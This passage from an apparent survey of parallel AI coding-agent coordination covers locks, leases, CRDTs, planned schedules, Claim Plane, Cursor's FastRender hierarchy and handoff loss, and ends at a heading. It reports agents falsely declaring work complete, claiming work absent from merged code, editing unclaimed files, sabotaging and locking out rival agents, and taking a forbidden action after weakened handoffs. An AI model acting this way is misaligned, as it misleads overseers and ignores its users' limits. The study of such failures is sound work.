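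Each agent ran in its own container (an isolated environment) with its own copy of the repository. To claim a task, it wrote a text file into a shared folder, such as `current_tasks/parse_if_statement.txt`, and pushed it. Git rejects a push from a copy that lacks the latest changes, so the second agent to claim a task had to fetch the first agent's file, saw that the task was taken and picked another. After finishing, an agent merged the others' changes into its own copy, pushed the result and deleted the task file. A new session then began with an empty context window. Merge conflicts were frequent, but the agents could usually resolve them.

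This worked well while there were many failing tests, because each agent could take a different one. Once the compiler passed 99% of the tests, each agent tried to compile a different open-source program, such as the databases SQLite and Redis.

The Linux kernel was different because it counted as one huge task. Every agent ran into the same bug, fixed it and overwrote the others' fixes, so 16 agents achieved no more than one would have. The task locks still worked, but they can only spread agents out when there are several tasks to choose from.

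Carlini created more tasks by using GCC, an established C compiler, as a reference:

1. A script compiled a random majority of the kernel's files with GCC and the rest with the agents' compiler.
2. If the resulting kernel worked, the agents' compiler had handled its share of the files correctly.
3. If it failed, the script recompiled some of those files with GCC to narrow down where the bug was.

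Agents testing different sets of files found different bugs and could work in parallel again. Some pairs of files still failed together even though each file worked alone, and finding those pairs took another search method.

The project took nearly 2,000 sessions over two weeks and cost just under $20,000. The agents produced about 100,000 lines of code, and their compiler can build a working Linux 6.9 for three types of processor. But on one of these types it has to call GCC for an early part of the startup code, and the programs it compiles run more slowly than those GCC compiles with all optimizations turned off. Near the end, new features kept breaking old ones, so Carlini added stricter automated tests that changes had to pass before they could go in.

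The GCC trick would be hard to repeat on most projects because no finished version of the software exists. Teams can still look for other ways to split one large failure into several small ones, such as testing individual components. Carlini steered the agents mostly through tests rather than by reading their code, and was uneasy about programmers releasing software they have never personally verified.

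### Claims that expire

Carlini once saw an agent accidentally shut down its own process. If an agent does this while holding a lock, the lock may stay in place until somebody removes it. A common solution is a lease, which is a claim with a time limit. The agent renews it by sending regular signals called heartbeats. If the heartbeats stop, the lease runs out and another agent can take over.

A heartbeat only shows that a program is running. *Agent Status Protocol (ASP)* (2026), a proposed standard for how agents report their state, notes that one part of a program can keep sending heartbeats while the part doing the work is stuck. It therefore adds a counter that must rise with every completed step, such as a model call. If the counter stops for too long, the server marks the agent as stalled. An agent that keeps trying the same failed fix would still pass this check, since each attempt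 raises the counter.

A lease can also run out while its holder is still working. Kleppmann (2016) explains how a program may pause for longer than its lease lasts, then resume and write as if it still held the lease, even though another program may have since taken a lease on the same data. *Claim Plane* (Nikolaev, 2026) prevents such writes with fencing tokens, which are numbers that increase with every new lease. If the old holder has number 7 and the new one has number 8, the system refuses any further write with number 7.

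If the time limit is too short, a second agent may repeat work that the first is about to finish, but if it is too long, everyone waits for an agent that has crashed. Since some tasks take far longer than others, *Agent Status Protocol (ASP)* recommends setting limits for each agent and type of task.

### Optimistic concurrency control

Optimistic concurrency control lets everyone work without locks, but rejects a write if the data has changed since the agent read it. Liu and colleagues built a system called STORM that does this for coding agents in a shared folder:

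1. Every file has a version number, which an agent receives when it reads the file.
2. When the agent wants to save a change, STORM checks whether any file it has read now has a newer version.
3. If not, STORM saves the change and raises the edited file's version number.
4. Otherwise, STORM rejects the change and shows the agent what is different. It also briefly reserves the file for that agent, so that two agents don't keep invalidating each other's work.

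For example, an agent reads version 3 of `contacts.py` and writes code in `invite.py` that calls `find`. If another agent has meanwhile saved version 4, STORM rejects the new code. With separate worktrees, the problem would not have appeared until the merge. The check can't help if an agent never opened the file it depends on, or if two agents write the same helper function in different files. STORM also prompts agents to leave short comments explaining their edits, which may reveal some of these problems.

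With Claude Sonnet 4.6, four agents using STORM scored 82.5% on Commit0-Lite, compared with 63.8% for worktrees and 66.4% for a single agent. STORM also beat worktrees with Qwen 3.6 Plus and DeepSeek V4 Pro. With those two models, it passed more tests in total than the single agent, but the single agent had a slightly higher average score per project. STORM's Sonnet runs cost $292 and took about 13 hours, compared with roughly $66 and six and a half hours for the single agent, judging by the efficiency figures Liu and colleagues give. On PaperBench, where agents rebuild the code behind research papers, STORM scored only slightly higher than worktrees, 74.1 to 72.7.

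Lyu and colleagues got much worse results from optimistic control. In their conflicting tasks, agents had to start over an average of 0.95 times per run, used 1.83 times as many tokens as agents taking turns, and were slightly slower. This is probably because their version threw away all of an agent's work after a conflict, as databases do, while STORM rejects a single write and lets the agent revise it.

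The proposed system instead notifies an agent of what has changed and lets it repair only the affected parts. This was 1.4 times as fast as having agents take turns and used only 15% more tokens. But in 5 of 100 runs, an agent received the notice and misjudged whether it mattered.

### Data structures that merge every edit

A conflict-free replicated data type (CRDT) is a data structure that combines all edits automatically. Online text editors use CRDTs to let several people type in the same document. The editor records each insertion or deletion as a separate operation with its own identifier, instead of saving whole files. Every copy of the document eventually receives all the operations, and a fixed rule orders insertions made at the same place. All copies therefore end up with the same text, whichever edits arrived first.

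This prevents lost updates, but the combined text may not be a working program. *AgentRoom* (Cho and Lee, 2026) points out that if two agents insert incompatible versions of a function's first line at the same place, both survive and the code no longer compiles. The merged code can also compile but be wrong. In the sorting example, a CRDT could keep both agents' `return` lines, and Python would run the first and never reach the second. Git would have reported a merge conflict there, which somebody would have had to look at, but with a CRDT the semantic conflict can go unnoticed.

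*CodeCRDT* (Pugachev, 2025) tested the approach in 600 runs on six small web programming tasks. Each agent claimed a part of the code by writing its name next to it, waiting 50 milliseconds and checking whether its name was still there. No merge failed. On some tasks, parallel agents were up to 21.1% faster than agents working in sequence, but on others they were up to 39.4% slower, partly because they wrote much more code. Pugachev inspected 60 runs by hand and estimated that 5–10% had semantic conflicts. This estimate is rough, particularly because the paper also gives figures of 20% for simple tasks and 80% for complex ones. If those are both rates, the overall rate can't be as low as 5–10%.

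Cho and Lee added claims on whole files to a CRDT folder. They calculate how likely agents are to choose the same file without claims. If *N* agents each pick one of *K* files at random, the probability that at least two pick the same one is

*p* = 1 − (1 − 1/*K*)(1 − 2/*K*) … (1 − (*N* − 1)/*K*)

If each agent picks one file at random, the chance that at least two pick the same file is 20% for two agents and five files. It rises to about 62% for 10 agents and 50 files, even though there are twice as many files per agent. Real agents are likely to collide more often because they tend to judge the same files to be important.

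An AI judge rated the quality of a large accounting program from 0 to 1. Two agents with the full system, which includes claims and messages, scored 0.669, compared with 0.544 for a single agent and 0.575 for two agents with only the CRDT folder. Two agents with the folder and instructions to coordinate, but no coordination tools, scored 0.588. That condition had only seven runs, so the further gain from claims and messages could be due to chance. The system refused a second claim on a file, but an agent could still edit the file without a claim, and some did when a teammate stalled.

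### NP-Bench

Planned schedules avoid many clashes by separating tasks before any agent starts. Muku (2026) tested this approach in *Verifying Coordination in Parallel Coding Agents* with a benchmark called NP-Bench, which compares three conditions: no coordination, a warning after another agent has begun to edit a relevant file, and a plan made in advance. The planner receives a list of the files each task will change and the code the task relies on. It keeps apart tasks that change the same file, and merges a changed function before the code that calls it.

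In nine scripted scenarios without live agents, the combined code worked in one case without coordination, four with warnings and all nine with a plan. There were 13, 12 and 0 merge conflicts, respectively. Warnings worked as well as plans when one task followed another, but came too late when agents worked at the same time. The perfect result for planning isn't surprising, because scripted agents that change different files can't cause merge conflicts. Muku recognizes that it is more important to know whether real agents follow the plan.

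Live agents then worked on a program that handles invoices. One agent converted an amount from dollars to cents and renamed the field, while another wrote code that used the field. Claude Opus 4.8 succeeded in all 15 runs with a plan and in none of 15 under either of the other conditions. With a plan, GPT-5-Codex succeeded in all five runs and Claude Haiku 4.5 in three of five. Neither succeeded without one.

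This doesn't show that planning ahead was the reason. The warnings indicated only that somebody might be editing a file, whereas the plan included the new field name and an explanation of the change. The experiment by Xia and colleagues with short descriptions of finished changes suggests that a warning with the same details might have worked nearly as well if it came early enough.

It is also unclear how reliably agents stay within their assigned files. None of the five agents in Muku's test strayed, but with so few runs the true rate of straying could be as high as about 43%. Liu and colleagues report that in their experiments agents frequently broke such instructions. Muku also wrote the lists of files by hand, so the benchmark doesn't test whether an agent could have predicted them.

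### A schedule for four tasks

Suppose the address book program needs these four changes:

| Task | Changes | Relies on |
|---|---|---|
| A: make `find` return a dictionary | `contacts.py` | Nothing new |
| B: send invitations by email | `invite.py` | `find` |
| C: print address labels | `labels.py` | `find` |
| D: check phone numbers in `add` | `contacts.py` | Nothing new |

If each task takes an hour and merging takes no time, one agent needs four hours. A team could use any of these schedules:

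| Schedule | First hour | Second hour | Merge order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finish `find` first | A | B, C, D | A, then the others in any order |
| Muku's planner, by file | A, B, C | D | A, D, B, C |
| Separate by function | A, B, C, D | None | A, then the others in any order |

Finishing `find` first takes two hours. A and D can't overlap because they change the same file. B and C can use the real function from the start.

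Muku's rules let B and C start at once, using a description of what `find` will return. This also takes two hours, because D still has to wait for A. Since B and C rely on `contacts.py`, the planner also makes them wait for D to merge, even though they use nothing that D changes. Starting early saves no time here and adds a risk. The agent on task A may discover that a dictionary with one entry per name can't hold two people called Adam, and choose another format. The code for B and C would then have to change.

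Separating tasks by function takes only an hour, but more can go wrong. Git has to combine two sets of edits to `contacts.py`, and the description of `find` has to be right. If A turns out to need changes to `add` too, it clashes with D. In the schedule that finishes `find` first, the same mistake does no harm because D hasn't started.

### Claim Plane

Nikolaev's Claim Plane tries to keep the benefits of planning while allowing for agents that discover more work along the way. Before editing anything, an agent must submit a declaration that names the version of the code it is starting from and lists the files or lines it will edit separately from those it might edit. The declaration can also list the code the edits depend on and the tests they should pass.

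Ordinary software, not a language model, compares the changes an agent declares with those of other active agents. It can let the agents work in parallel, make them work one after another, or ask for a new plan. Changes declared only as possible don't reserve anything at first. When the agent tries to make one, the system checks again for clashes and either extends the agent's permission or refuses the edit. It blocks any edit the agent didn't declare, provided all edits go through the system.

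In a second *Claim Plane* paper, Nikolaev (2026) tested 30 pairs of features from CooperBench, half of which the benchmark labels as conflicting. DeepSeek V4 Pro wrote the declarations and the smaller DeepSeek V4 Flash wrote the code. Each pair ran three times under each of four conditions, for 360 runs. The static version treated all possible changes as definite, while the dynamic version used the two-step process.

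| Condition | Both features worked | Conflicting pairs put in sequence | Other pairs put in sequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parallel without control | 23.3% | 0% | 0% |
| Static Claim Plane | 50.0% | 100% | 93.3% |
| Dynamic Claim Plane | 22.2% | 66.7% | 13.3% |
| Always in sequence | 50.0% | 100% | 100% |

The static version more than doubled the success rate by making almost all agents take turns. Running all pairs in sequence worked equally well and cost about a quarter as much, because it needed no declarations. The pairs came from only seven underlying tasks, so the size of the gain is very uncertain, with a 95% interval from 10 to 60 percentage points.

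The dynamic version was much better at telling which pairs could work in parallel, but it blocked 46 of its 90 runs because an agent tried to edit code it hadn't declared. In 45 of these, the agent had declared the right file but not the right lines. The edit was within ten lines of a declared area in 15 of those cases and farther away in the other 30. Agents apparently predict quite well which files they will need, but poorly where in those files they will work. They had help with these predictions, since the researcher used the benchmark's reference solutions to show them the relevant code. Nikolaev proposes letting agents amend their declarations instead of stopping them, but hasn't yet tested this.

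### What people can see and veto before code is written

The methods differ greatly in how much they reveal before an agent starts writing:

| Method | What a person can see in advance | If an agent misjudges its scope |
|---|---|---|
| Worktree | Only the request | Nothing happens until the merge |
| Lock or lease | Who has taken which task or file | The agent needs another lock, or edits code that its task lock doesn't protect |
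| Optimistic control | Only the request | The system rejects edits based on outdated files, and the agent revises them |
| CRDT | Only the request, although edits appear live | Both agents' edits stay in the file |
| Planned schedule | All tasks, their files and their order | The agent must leave work undone or break the plan |
| Claim Plane | Intended and possible edits, dependencies and tests | The system blocks the edit |

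Schedules and declarations give people the best opportunity to object. Someone can read the four-task plan in a minute and remove a task before an agent starts it. But a list of files only shows where an agent will work. It could alert a person that an agent is about to edit the payment code, but not that a new version of `find` loses one of two people with the same name. None of these studies tested whether people notice mistakes in such plans.

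A written plan may also be approved before anyone has a chance to veto it. In Claude Code's agent teams, an agent can first prepare a plan without permission to edit. According to Anthropic, the software then approves the plan as soon as it arrives, without the lead agent reviewing it. The person may still get requests to permit individual edits and commands, but each request shows only a small part of the work, so these are a poor substitute for reviewing the plan.

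If a person had to approve every plan, they would also have to approve any change that goes beyond it. In Nikolaev's dynamic condition, this would have added at least one request in about half of the runs. Approving whole files instead of line ranges would have avoided nearly all of these requests, but fewer agents could have worked in parallel.

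## Dividing the work: equal agents, planners and workers

Claims and schedules determine who may change which code, but someone still has to decide what the tasks are. Teams of agents can do this in three ways, which differ mainly in who keeps track of the overall goal.

In flat coordination, all agents have equal status, and each picks its next task after looking at what the others are doing. No agent is responsible for reaching the whole goal, though every agent may know it. Carlini's 16 agents wrote a C compiler this way, without an orchestrator.

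In central orchestration, one agent takes the overall goal, splits it into tasks and assigns them to worker agents, which usually see only their own task. Developers call the coordinating agent a planner, manager, lead or orchestrator.

In a recursive hierarchy, only the root planner holds the whole goal. It can pass part of the goal to a subplanner, which can divide its part again. In the address book program, the root planner might give a subplanner everything to do with importing contacts, and the subplanner might ask a worker to write the code that reads one file format.

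Adding layers of planners lets a team grow without giving any planner more agents to track. If each planner can track 20 agents, one planner can direct 20 workers, two layers of planners can direct 400, and three layers can direct 8,000. But with each added layer, the goal passes through one more agent before it reaches the worker that writes the code.

### Cursor's agents of equal status

Cursor tried all three while getting agents to write a web browser. Wilson Lin, the engineer in charge, described the work in early 2026 in *Scaling long-running autonomous coding* and at greater length in *Towards self-driving codebases*.

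Lin began with a single agent, which wrote a detailed plan and then needed repeated reminders to keep going. It lost track of its work and announced success far too early. Launching several agents by hand on separate parts of the plan produced more code, but the results weren't much better.

The agents in the first real team were all equals. Each recorded what it was doing in a shared file, which it had to lock before updating. Twenty agents produced only as much as one to three would, because they spent most of their time waiting for the lock. Some failed to release it, and others wrote to the file without taking it. More detailed instructions didn't help.

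Cursor then switched to optimistic concurrency control for the shared file. This was simpler and more robust, but the agents avoided hard tasks and made small, safe changes, a problem that no locking method could fix. The project went for long periods without real progress. A hard task often touches many files, so an agent that tries to stay out of the others' way has a reason to avoid it. Carlini's agents probably had less of this problem because failing tests gave them ready-made tasks.

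### From one executor to a tree of planners

Cursor's next design had four roles. A planner wrote out the approach, an executor was responsible for carrying it out, workers did the tasks the executor assigned, and a judge decided after each round whether to run another. This made an agent responsible for the hard parts, but every round took as long as its slowest worker, and agents that started in a wrong direction couldn't correct themselves until the next round.

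To make the system more flexible, Cursor merged the planner into the executor, let it run continuously and removed the judge. The executor could now change the plan at any time. It also had to do research, assign tasks, check on workers, review and edit code, merge the results and decide when the project was finished. It began to pause at random, stop its own agents, do the workers' jobs itself and declare the work complete when it wasn't. Lin concluded that the executor had too many roles at once.

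The final design spreads these roles over a tree:

1. The root planner receives the person's instructions, studies the current code and writes tasks. It does no coding and doesn't know which agents pick up its tasks.
2. If its job is too big, it creates subplanners, each fully responsible for one part. Subplanners can do the same.
3. A worker takes one task and completes it in its own copy of the repository, without contacting any other agent.
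4. The worker then writes a handoff, a report that covers what it did, any concerns, and where it departed from the task. The system delivers it to the planner that set the task.
5. The planner reads the handoff, fetches the latest code and can set new tasks, even if it had considered its part finished.

In January 2026, Cursor announced that this system had worked on the browser, FastRender, for close to a week. Lin wrote in a longer account the following month that the agents needed no human intervention once they had started, and that they peaked at about 1,000 commits an hour. Their average rate must have been much lower, because the repository had nearly 30,000 commits, or fewer than 180 an hour even if the agents made all of them in that one week. In an interview that Willison (2026) published as *Wilson Lin on FastRender*, Lin said that roughly 2,000 agents ran at once at the peak,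 with about 300 on each machine.

### Why Cursor removed the integrator

An earlier version of the tree included an integrator, an agent that checked and merged all work. With hundreds of workers, the single integrator became a bottleneck. At 1,000 commits an hour, it would have had 3.6 seconds for each, too little to read a change, let alone test it. Cursor removed the integrator and had workers merge their own changes.

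Cursor also stopped requiring every commit to be correct. With that requirement, one misspelled name could hold up the whole team, and many workers would abandon their own tasks to fix the same error, getting in each other's way. After the change, some agent usually fixed the error within a few commits. Lin says the error rate stayed small and constant, but gives no figures. For releases, Lin suggests a separate branch where an agent regularly takes a snapshot of the code and fixes whatever is broken.

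The argument is reasonable for errors that a compiler or test reveals, since the next agent to build the program will run into them. It is much weaker for semantic conflicts that no test checks for, because nothing prompts an agent to fix them. Constant small breakage is also awkward for people, who can't easily tell whether a fault in the main branch will be gone in five minutes or has been there for days.

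### How good the browser was

Two days after Cursor's announcement, the blog post *Cursor's latest "browser experiment" implied success without evidence* (embedding-shapes, 2026) reported that the browser failed to compile, with 34 errors. Automated checks on the main branch were also failing, and none of the latest 100 commits compiled cleanly. Earlier versions may have worked, since 100 commits take only six minutes at the peak rate. But Cursor had not marked any version as working, so outsiders had no reliable version to try.

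Within a week, people could run the browser. Willison found pages legible and mostly correct, with obvious glitches. In Lin's demonstration, GitHub, Wikipedia and CNN loaded a little slowly but were usable. JavaScript, which most modern sites need, didn't work because an agent had switched it off while other agents were still building support for it. Cursor never intended the browser for everyday use, and one of its engineers told Goldman (2026), in *Cursor used a swarm of AI agents powered by OpenAI*, that he wouldn't switch to it from Chrome.

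Software Improvement Group's *We analyzed the code of Cursor's AI-built browser FastRender* (2026) gave the browser's code 1.3 out of 5 stars for maintainability, among the worst 5% of systems the company sees. Changes would take about four times as long as in a four-star codebase. The architecture scored 2.1 because the components depended too heavily on one another. The company sells the tool that produced these ratings, and it did not test how well the browser displays pages. The ratings still matter for oversight because a person can't easily check tightly connected code one part at a time.

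Willison (2026) also described a project in which one engineer with a single agent built a solid basic renderer in three days, using 20,000 lines of code. FastRender had over a million lines and attempted much more, so the two aren't directly comparable. But the smaller project shows that a large team of agents isn't necessary to render simple pages.

### Rebuilding SQLite

Cursor later redesigned the system and tested the old and new versions on another project. Lin's *Agent swarms and the new model economics* describes how each version tried to rebuild the database program SQLite from its 835-page manual, without its source code or internet access. Cursor graded the results with a large set of database queries that the agents didn't know about. After four hours, the new version answered between 73% and 85% of the queries correctly, depending on the models, and the old one between 11% and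 77%. All the new version's runs eventually reached 100%.

The contrast was greatest with the model Grok 4.5:

| | Old version | New version |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome | Paused before the two-hour mark | 80% correct after four hours |
| Commits in about two hours | 68,000 | About 1,000 |
| Merge conflicts | More than 70,000 | Fewer than 1,000 in four hours |
| Conflicts in the most contested file | 7,771 | 47 |
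| Separate code packages | 54, including three for SQL | 9 |

The old version had about one conflict per commit. If the new version kept up its early pace, it had at most about one conflict for every two commits. Most of the drop in conflicts therefore came from making far fewer commits. This fits Lin's view that much of the earlier activity was busywork.

In the old version, two planners could unknowingly design the same component, or repeatedly undo each other's changes. Planners now have to make design decisions themselves instead of leaving them to workers, and ensure that the same question isn't decided in two branches of the tree. They also record their decisions in shared documents.

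Cursor also partly reversed its earlier view on merging. In January, Lin wrote that workers could handle conflicts themselves, but by July Lin had found that they tended to overwrite the other change or give up their own. A neutral agent now resolves conflicts. Unlike the old integrator, it steps in only when there is a conflict, so most work doesn't have to wait for it.

These results come from Cursor's own tests, apparently with one run per combination of models and version. They show that the new hierarchy works better than the old one, but not that a hierarchy beats a single agent. Cursor also ran two models alone, but graded those runs only informally.

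### A manager with a dependency graph

Geng and Neubig's study does include that comparison. In their system, CAID, a central manager works as follows:

1. It studies the project and draws a dependency graph, in which an arrow from one piece of work to another means that the second relies on the first.
2. It gets the project into a runnable state, adding placeholders for missing functions if necessary, so that all workers start from the same base.
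3. It groups closely connected files and gives each group to one worker. A piece of work becomes available only after the manager has merged everything it relies on.
4. Each worker tests its own code before committing it. The manager merges the commit, updates the graph and assigns the next task.

The table shows the average scores in percent, with two workers on PaperBench and four on Commit0-Lite.

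| Benchmark | Model | Single agent | CAID | Cost compared with single agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PaperBench | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 57.2 | 63.3 | 2.0 times |
| PaperBench | MiniMax 2.5 | 10.5 | 36.1 | 2.4 times |
| PaperBench | GLM 4.7 | 38.0 | 45.4 | 1.7 times |
| Commit0-Lite | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 53.1 | 59.1 | 4.3 times |
| Commit0-Lite | MiniMax 2.5 | 42.3 | 57.0 | 2.8 times |
| Commit0-Lite | GLM 4.7 | 42.9 | 46.5 | 2.9 times |

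The gains average about 13 and 8 percentage points over the three models. Geng and Neubig's summary gives 25.6 and 14.7, which are the figures for MiniMax 2.5, the model that gained the most on both benchmarks. CAID was slower than the single agent in every case. These gains may not hold for newer models. With Claude Sonnet 4.6, Liu and colleagues found that four agents in worktrees did slightly worse on Commit0-Lite than one agent.

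A team's results depend heavily on how the manager assigns work. In one run on a machine-learning library, the manager never assigned a file that many tests relied on, and the team passed 8.7% of the tests. In another run it assigned that file, and the team passed 34.3%. A single agent passed 17.4%. Adding workers doesn't make up for such a mistake and can make the manager's job harder. On Commit0-Lite, scores rose when the team grew from two workers to four but fell when it grew to eight.

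Having the manager review all code in every round raised the pass rate on eight of the libraries from 55.1% to 60.2%, but took about 64% longer. Cursor's integrator had the same trade-off, although the delay was tolerable with so few workers.

### Which work to delegate

A lead agent can delegate other work and do the coding itself. Samway, D'souza and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inference-Time Compute with Teams of Coding Agents*, asked teams to recreate a program that they could run but whose code they couldn't see. Teams did better than a single agent but cost three to seven times as much. The best value came from having workers explore the program and plan, while the lead wrote and checked all the code. These teams scored as well as teams that delegated every stage, at half the cost. Adding coders beyond four brought no clear benefit, because they spread the program over more files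 that the lead then had to fit together.

The advantage of delegating only the planning depends on the task. On Commit0-Lite, where the files and functions are already laid out, delegating the coding helped most.

The two groups also got different results with cheap workers. In Cursor's SQLite runs, an expensive planner with cheap workers produced a complete database for as little as $1,339, compared with $10,565 when GPT-5.5 did everything. In the experiments by Samway and colleagues, cheap coders brought the team's score below that of the strong model working alone. Cursor's workers had hours to correct their mistakes, which may explain the difference.

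Teams of hundreds are still unusual. *When Sub-Agents Work in Parallel* (2026) examined 354 runs for each of several coding agents that could create helpers at will. Codex's peak number of active helpers averaged only one to three, depending on the benchmark and difficulty.

### Larger runs in late 2026

The largest recent teams of agents have worked on mathematics. In September 2026, Anthropic published the first complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. Dozens of agents wrote it in 11 days, producing 13 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. Early attempts failed because the agents lost track of the state of the project. The team succeeded after moving to a platform that kept a shared graph of what had been proved and what was missing.

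In November, a team of 1,000 agents reproduced the proof in 28.7 hours without that platform. According to Zhang, Peng and colleagues (2026) in *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2*, the only structure Anthropic gave the team was one lead and 999 helpers. The agents used a shared database to claim tasks and exchange notes. Their proof was one-seventh as long as the original, but they had help, including a list of 60 statements to prove and 47 results from the earlier proof.

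Proofs suit this kind of division unusually well. Once somebody has stated an intermediate result precisely, an agent can prove it without knowing how others will use it, and Lean rejects any incorrect proof. Most software has no equally strict check. In Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), groups of up to 80 agents built an online fantasy game. Some groups chose their teams freely, some had prescribed roles, and some worked under an agent appointed as chief executive. The structure made little difference, and all the games were bad. A lead can't divide a goal well without a good idea of what the result should be like.

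### One place to state a goal and read progress

A hierarchy helps the person in charge by giving them one agent to instruct and one list to read. Lin's demonstration showed nine planners, 111 tasks in progress and 232 finished tasks on a single machine. A person can keep up with nine planners but could hardly follow every task under them.

Lin told Willison that once a run had started, people couldn't steer it, only stop it, even though they could see the work. Cursor chose this design, and hierarchies don't require it. During the September proof, a researcher occasionally told the agents which theorem to finish first. Cursor's *Introducing Long-running Agents* describes a product the company released later, in which the agent proposes a plan and waits before carrying it out.

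Initial instructions matter more if nobody can correct them later. Cursor asked its agents to implement web standards without saying which parts mattered most, and they spent a lot of effort on obscure features. The browser was supposed to be built from scratch, but the instructions didn't specify which parts the agents had to write themselves, so they used existing libraries for some of it. Listing the forbidden libraries in a later run fixed the problem. A developer working with one agent would probably have noticed the first unwanted library and objected, but in a large tree of agents, many workers may have built on it before anyone looks.

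### What handoffs lose

Even a clear instruction can change on its way down the tree. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) offers a simple model. If each handoff loses a share *ε* of what the principal wanted, the share lost after *k* handoffs is

1 − (1 − *ε*)^*k*

If each handoff loses 3%, five handoffs lose about 14%. The 3% is only an illustration, but whatever the rate, the total loss grows with the depth of the tree, not with the number of agents. With 400 workers under two layers of planners, an instruction passes from the person to the root planner, then to a subplanner and then to a worker, and these three handoffs lose about 9%. That figure is an average, and a misunderstanding by the root planner affects all 400 workers, rather than the 20 under a single subplanner.

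Some information is lost because the orchestrator leaves it out. *AppSci-Bench* (2026) found that in 29 of 292 software projects, the orchestrator knew a required detail but never passed it to the agent writing the code. *PerspectiveGap* (2026) reports that models writing instructions for a team also send some to the wrong member. In one test, this happened about a quarter of the time for two similar instructions.

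A summary can also mention a requirement without making clear that it is binding. Suppose a person says the address book program must not email real contacts until they have approved the wording. A planner might summarize this as "approval of the wording is pending", and a worker might then send the emails. *When "Must" Becomes "Maybe"* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested such cases with simulated office tasks. One agent correctly identified a missing approval, another wrote the handoff, and a third acted on it without access to the original rules. After repeated summarizing, 97.2% of the handoffs no longer presented the approval as a condition, and the last agent took the forbidden action in 31.9% of cases. It never did so when the researchers passed on the original condition unchanged.

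These rates are probably higher than in ordinary use, because the researchers chose kinds of handoff that were likely to weaken a requirement and told the last agent to rely on what it received. But the problem is easy to fix. In a further test, adding the full condition back to damaged handoffs cut the rate of forbidden actions from 85.2% to zero. *Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood* (2026) traces most of the loss in long chains to agents summarizing earlier summaries, and finds that writing each summary from the original record removes most of that loss. Planners should therefore copy a person's firm requirements word for word instead of rephrasing them at each level.

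The same applies to reports sent up the hierarchy. A root planner's progress report may be based on subplanners' accounts of what workers wrote about their own code. In CooperBench, some agents reported work that the merged program didn't contain. The person at the top can't easily notice missing work unless the report links to the code and test results.

### Several principals and local planners

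All these hierarchies assume that one principal, or a group that agrees, is at the top. Mediratta and colleagues object that a single planner can't collect requests from thousands of independent people without becoming a bottleneck. In *MPAC*, Qian, Fang and Li (2026) raise an objection that would apply even if the planner were infinitely fast. They describe two engineers, Alice and Bob, whose agents are trying to change the same login code in different ways. Neither engineer has authority over the other's agent, so no planner can legitimately tell both agents what to do. Letting the engineers' two planners negotiate doesn't solve the problem, because nobody has the authority to settle a disagreement between the planners.

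Giving each component its own planner would largely answer the bottleneck objection, provided that the project divides into fairly independent parts. Cursor did something similar with its browser, which it divided into several work streams, each with its own instructions and its own tree on a separate machine. In a large project, each planner could receive every request that affects its component. No planner would then have to know about thousands of requests, and most requests would involve only one or two planners. However, FastRender's low architecture score suggests that a project may not divide into such independent parts.

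Using local planners doesn't settle who has authority. Cursor's work streams all served one company, which could choose any rule for resolving conflicts between planners, but independent principals have to agree on one. Alice and Bob are a slightly odd example, because engineers on the same team usually have a manager who can decide. Open-source projects have maintainers with the final say over merges. A local planner could act for whoever is responsible for its component and send them any requests that can't both be met. The problem Qian and colleagues describe is hardest when two organizations share code and nobody is in charge of both.

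Without such a person, the agents may settle the matter themselves. Anthropic had three agents, none of which knew about the others, convert the same program to different programming languages. They sabotaged one another's work, and in many runs one agent won by locking the others out. With the newer model Claude Mythos 5, 98% of runs ended in a truce, but in several of those the agents held a contest to see whose version ran fastest, and the losers gave up what their users had asked for.

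MPAC is designed to keep such decisions with people. Agents announce what they intend to change, and a coordinating program checks for overlaps. Conflicts go to the people responsible or to an arbiter they have agreed on. If nobody decides in time, the program blocks further changes to the disputed code, and only the agents that need that code have to wait for a decision.

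## Messages and interface agreements between agents

Cursor's workers reported only to the planner that set their task, so one worker's discovery reached another only if a planner passed it on. Many other systems let agents inform each other by sending direct messages, writing on a board that all agents can read, or attaching information to the code it concerns.

### Direct messages, boards and notes on code

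Direct messages work well when it is obvious which agent to ask, such as asking the author of `find` what it returns when nobody matches. Claude Code's agent teams have a mailbox for these messages alongside their shared task list, as Osmani describes in *Claude Code Swarms*. But the sender has to know who needs the information, and the recipient has to remember it at the right moment. In ParallACT, many messages went unread or came too late.

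With a board, the sender doesn't need to know who will use the information, and an agent that starts later can still find it. Researchers call this a blackboard system, which *ARIADNE* (2026) describes as a shared, structured workspace where agents build up partial results instead of talking to each other directly. The idea dates back to Hearsay-II, a speech recognition program from around 1980. According to *Decentralized Multi-Agent Systems with Shared Context* (2026), recent versions for language models still rely on a controlling agent, for example to choose who acts next. The paper's own system has no controller, and its coding agents claim tasks from a queue and add their findings to a shared record. However, agents must remember to check a board, and entries that don't concern them use up their context windows.

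Agents can attach information to code as a comment, a commit message or a record that the harness shows to any agent that opens the file. Neither the sender nor the reader then has to work out who needs it. This doesn't help with questions that aren't about a particular piece of code, such as whether to build a feature.

### A contract for one function

An interface contract is an agreement on the names, inputs and outputs through which two parts of a program meet. For the address book's search function, it could look like this:

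```python
def find(book: list[dict], text: str) -> list[dict]:
    """Return every contact whose name contains the text."""
    raise NotImplementedError
```

The first line, the function's signature, gives the name, the two inputs and the type of result, a list with one dictionary per contact. The last line makes the function a stub, a placeholder that causes an error if a program runs it.

Two agents can now work at the same time. One replaces the stub with a real search. The other writes code that uses the result:

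```python
def emails_of(book, text):
    return [contact["email"] for contact in find(book, text)]
```

Until the real search exists, the second agent can test its code with a stand-in that returns a list in the agreed form. Besides the signature, the agents have to agree that each contact has an entry called `email`.

Suppose the first agent later decides that `find` should return a dictionary with contact numbers as keys. `emails_of` would then loop over the numbers instead of the contacts, and crash. To avoid this, the agent has to change the contract as well as its own code. Someone then has to identify all the code that uses `find`, and the agents responsible for it have to learn about the change, then update and retest their code.

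Other changes don't affect the signature, so comparing the code with the signature won't reveal them. For example, if `find` starts to include archived contacts, it still returns a list of dictionaries, but `emails_of` now returns addresses that the user no longer wants to contact.

### How AECP works

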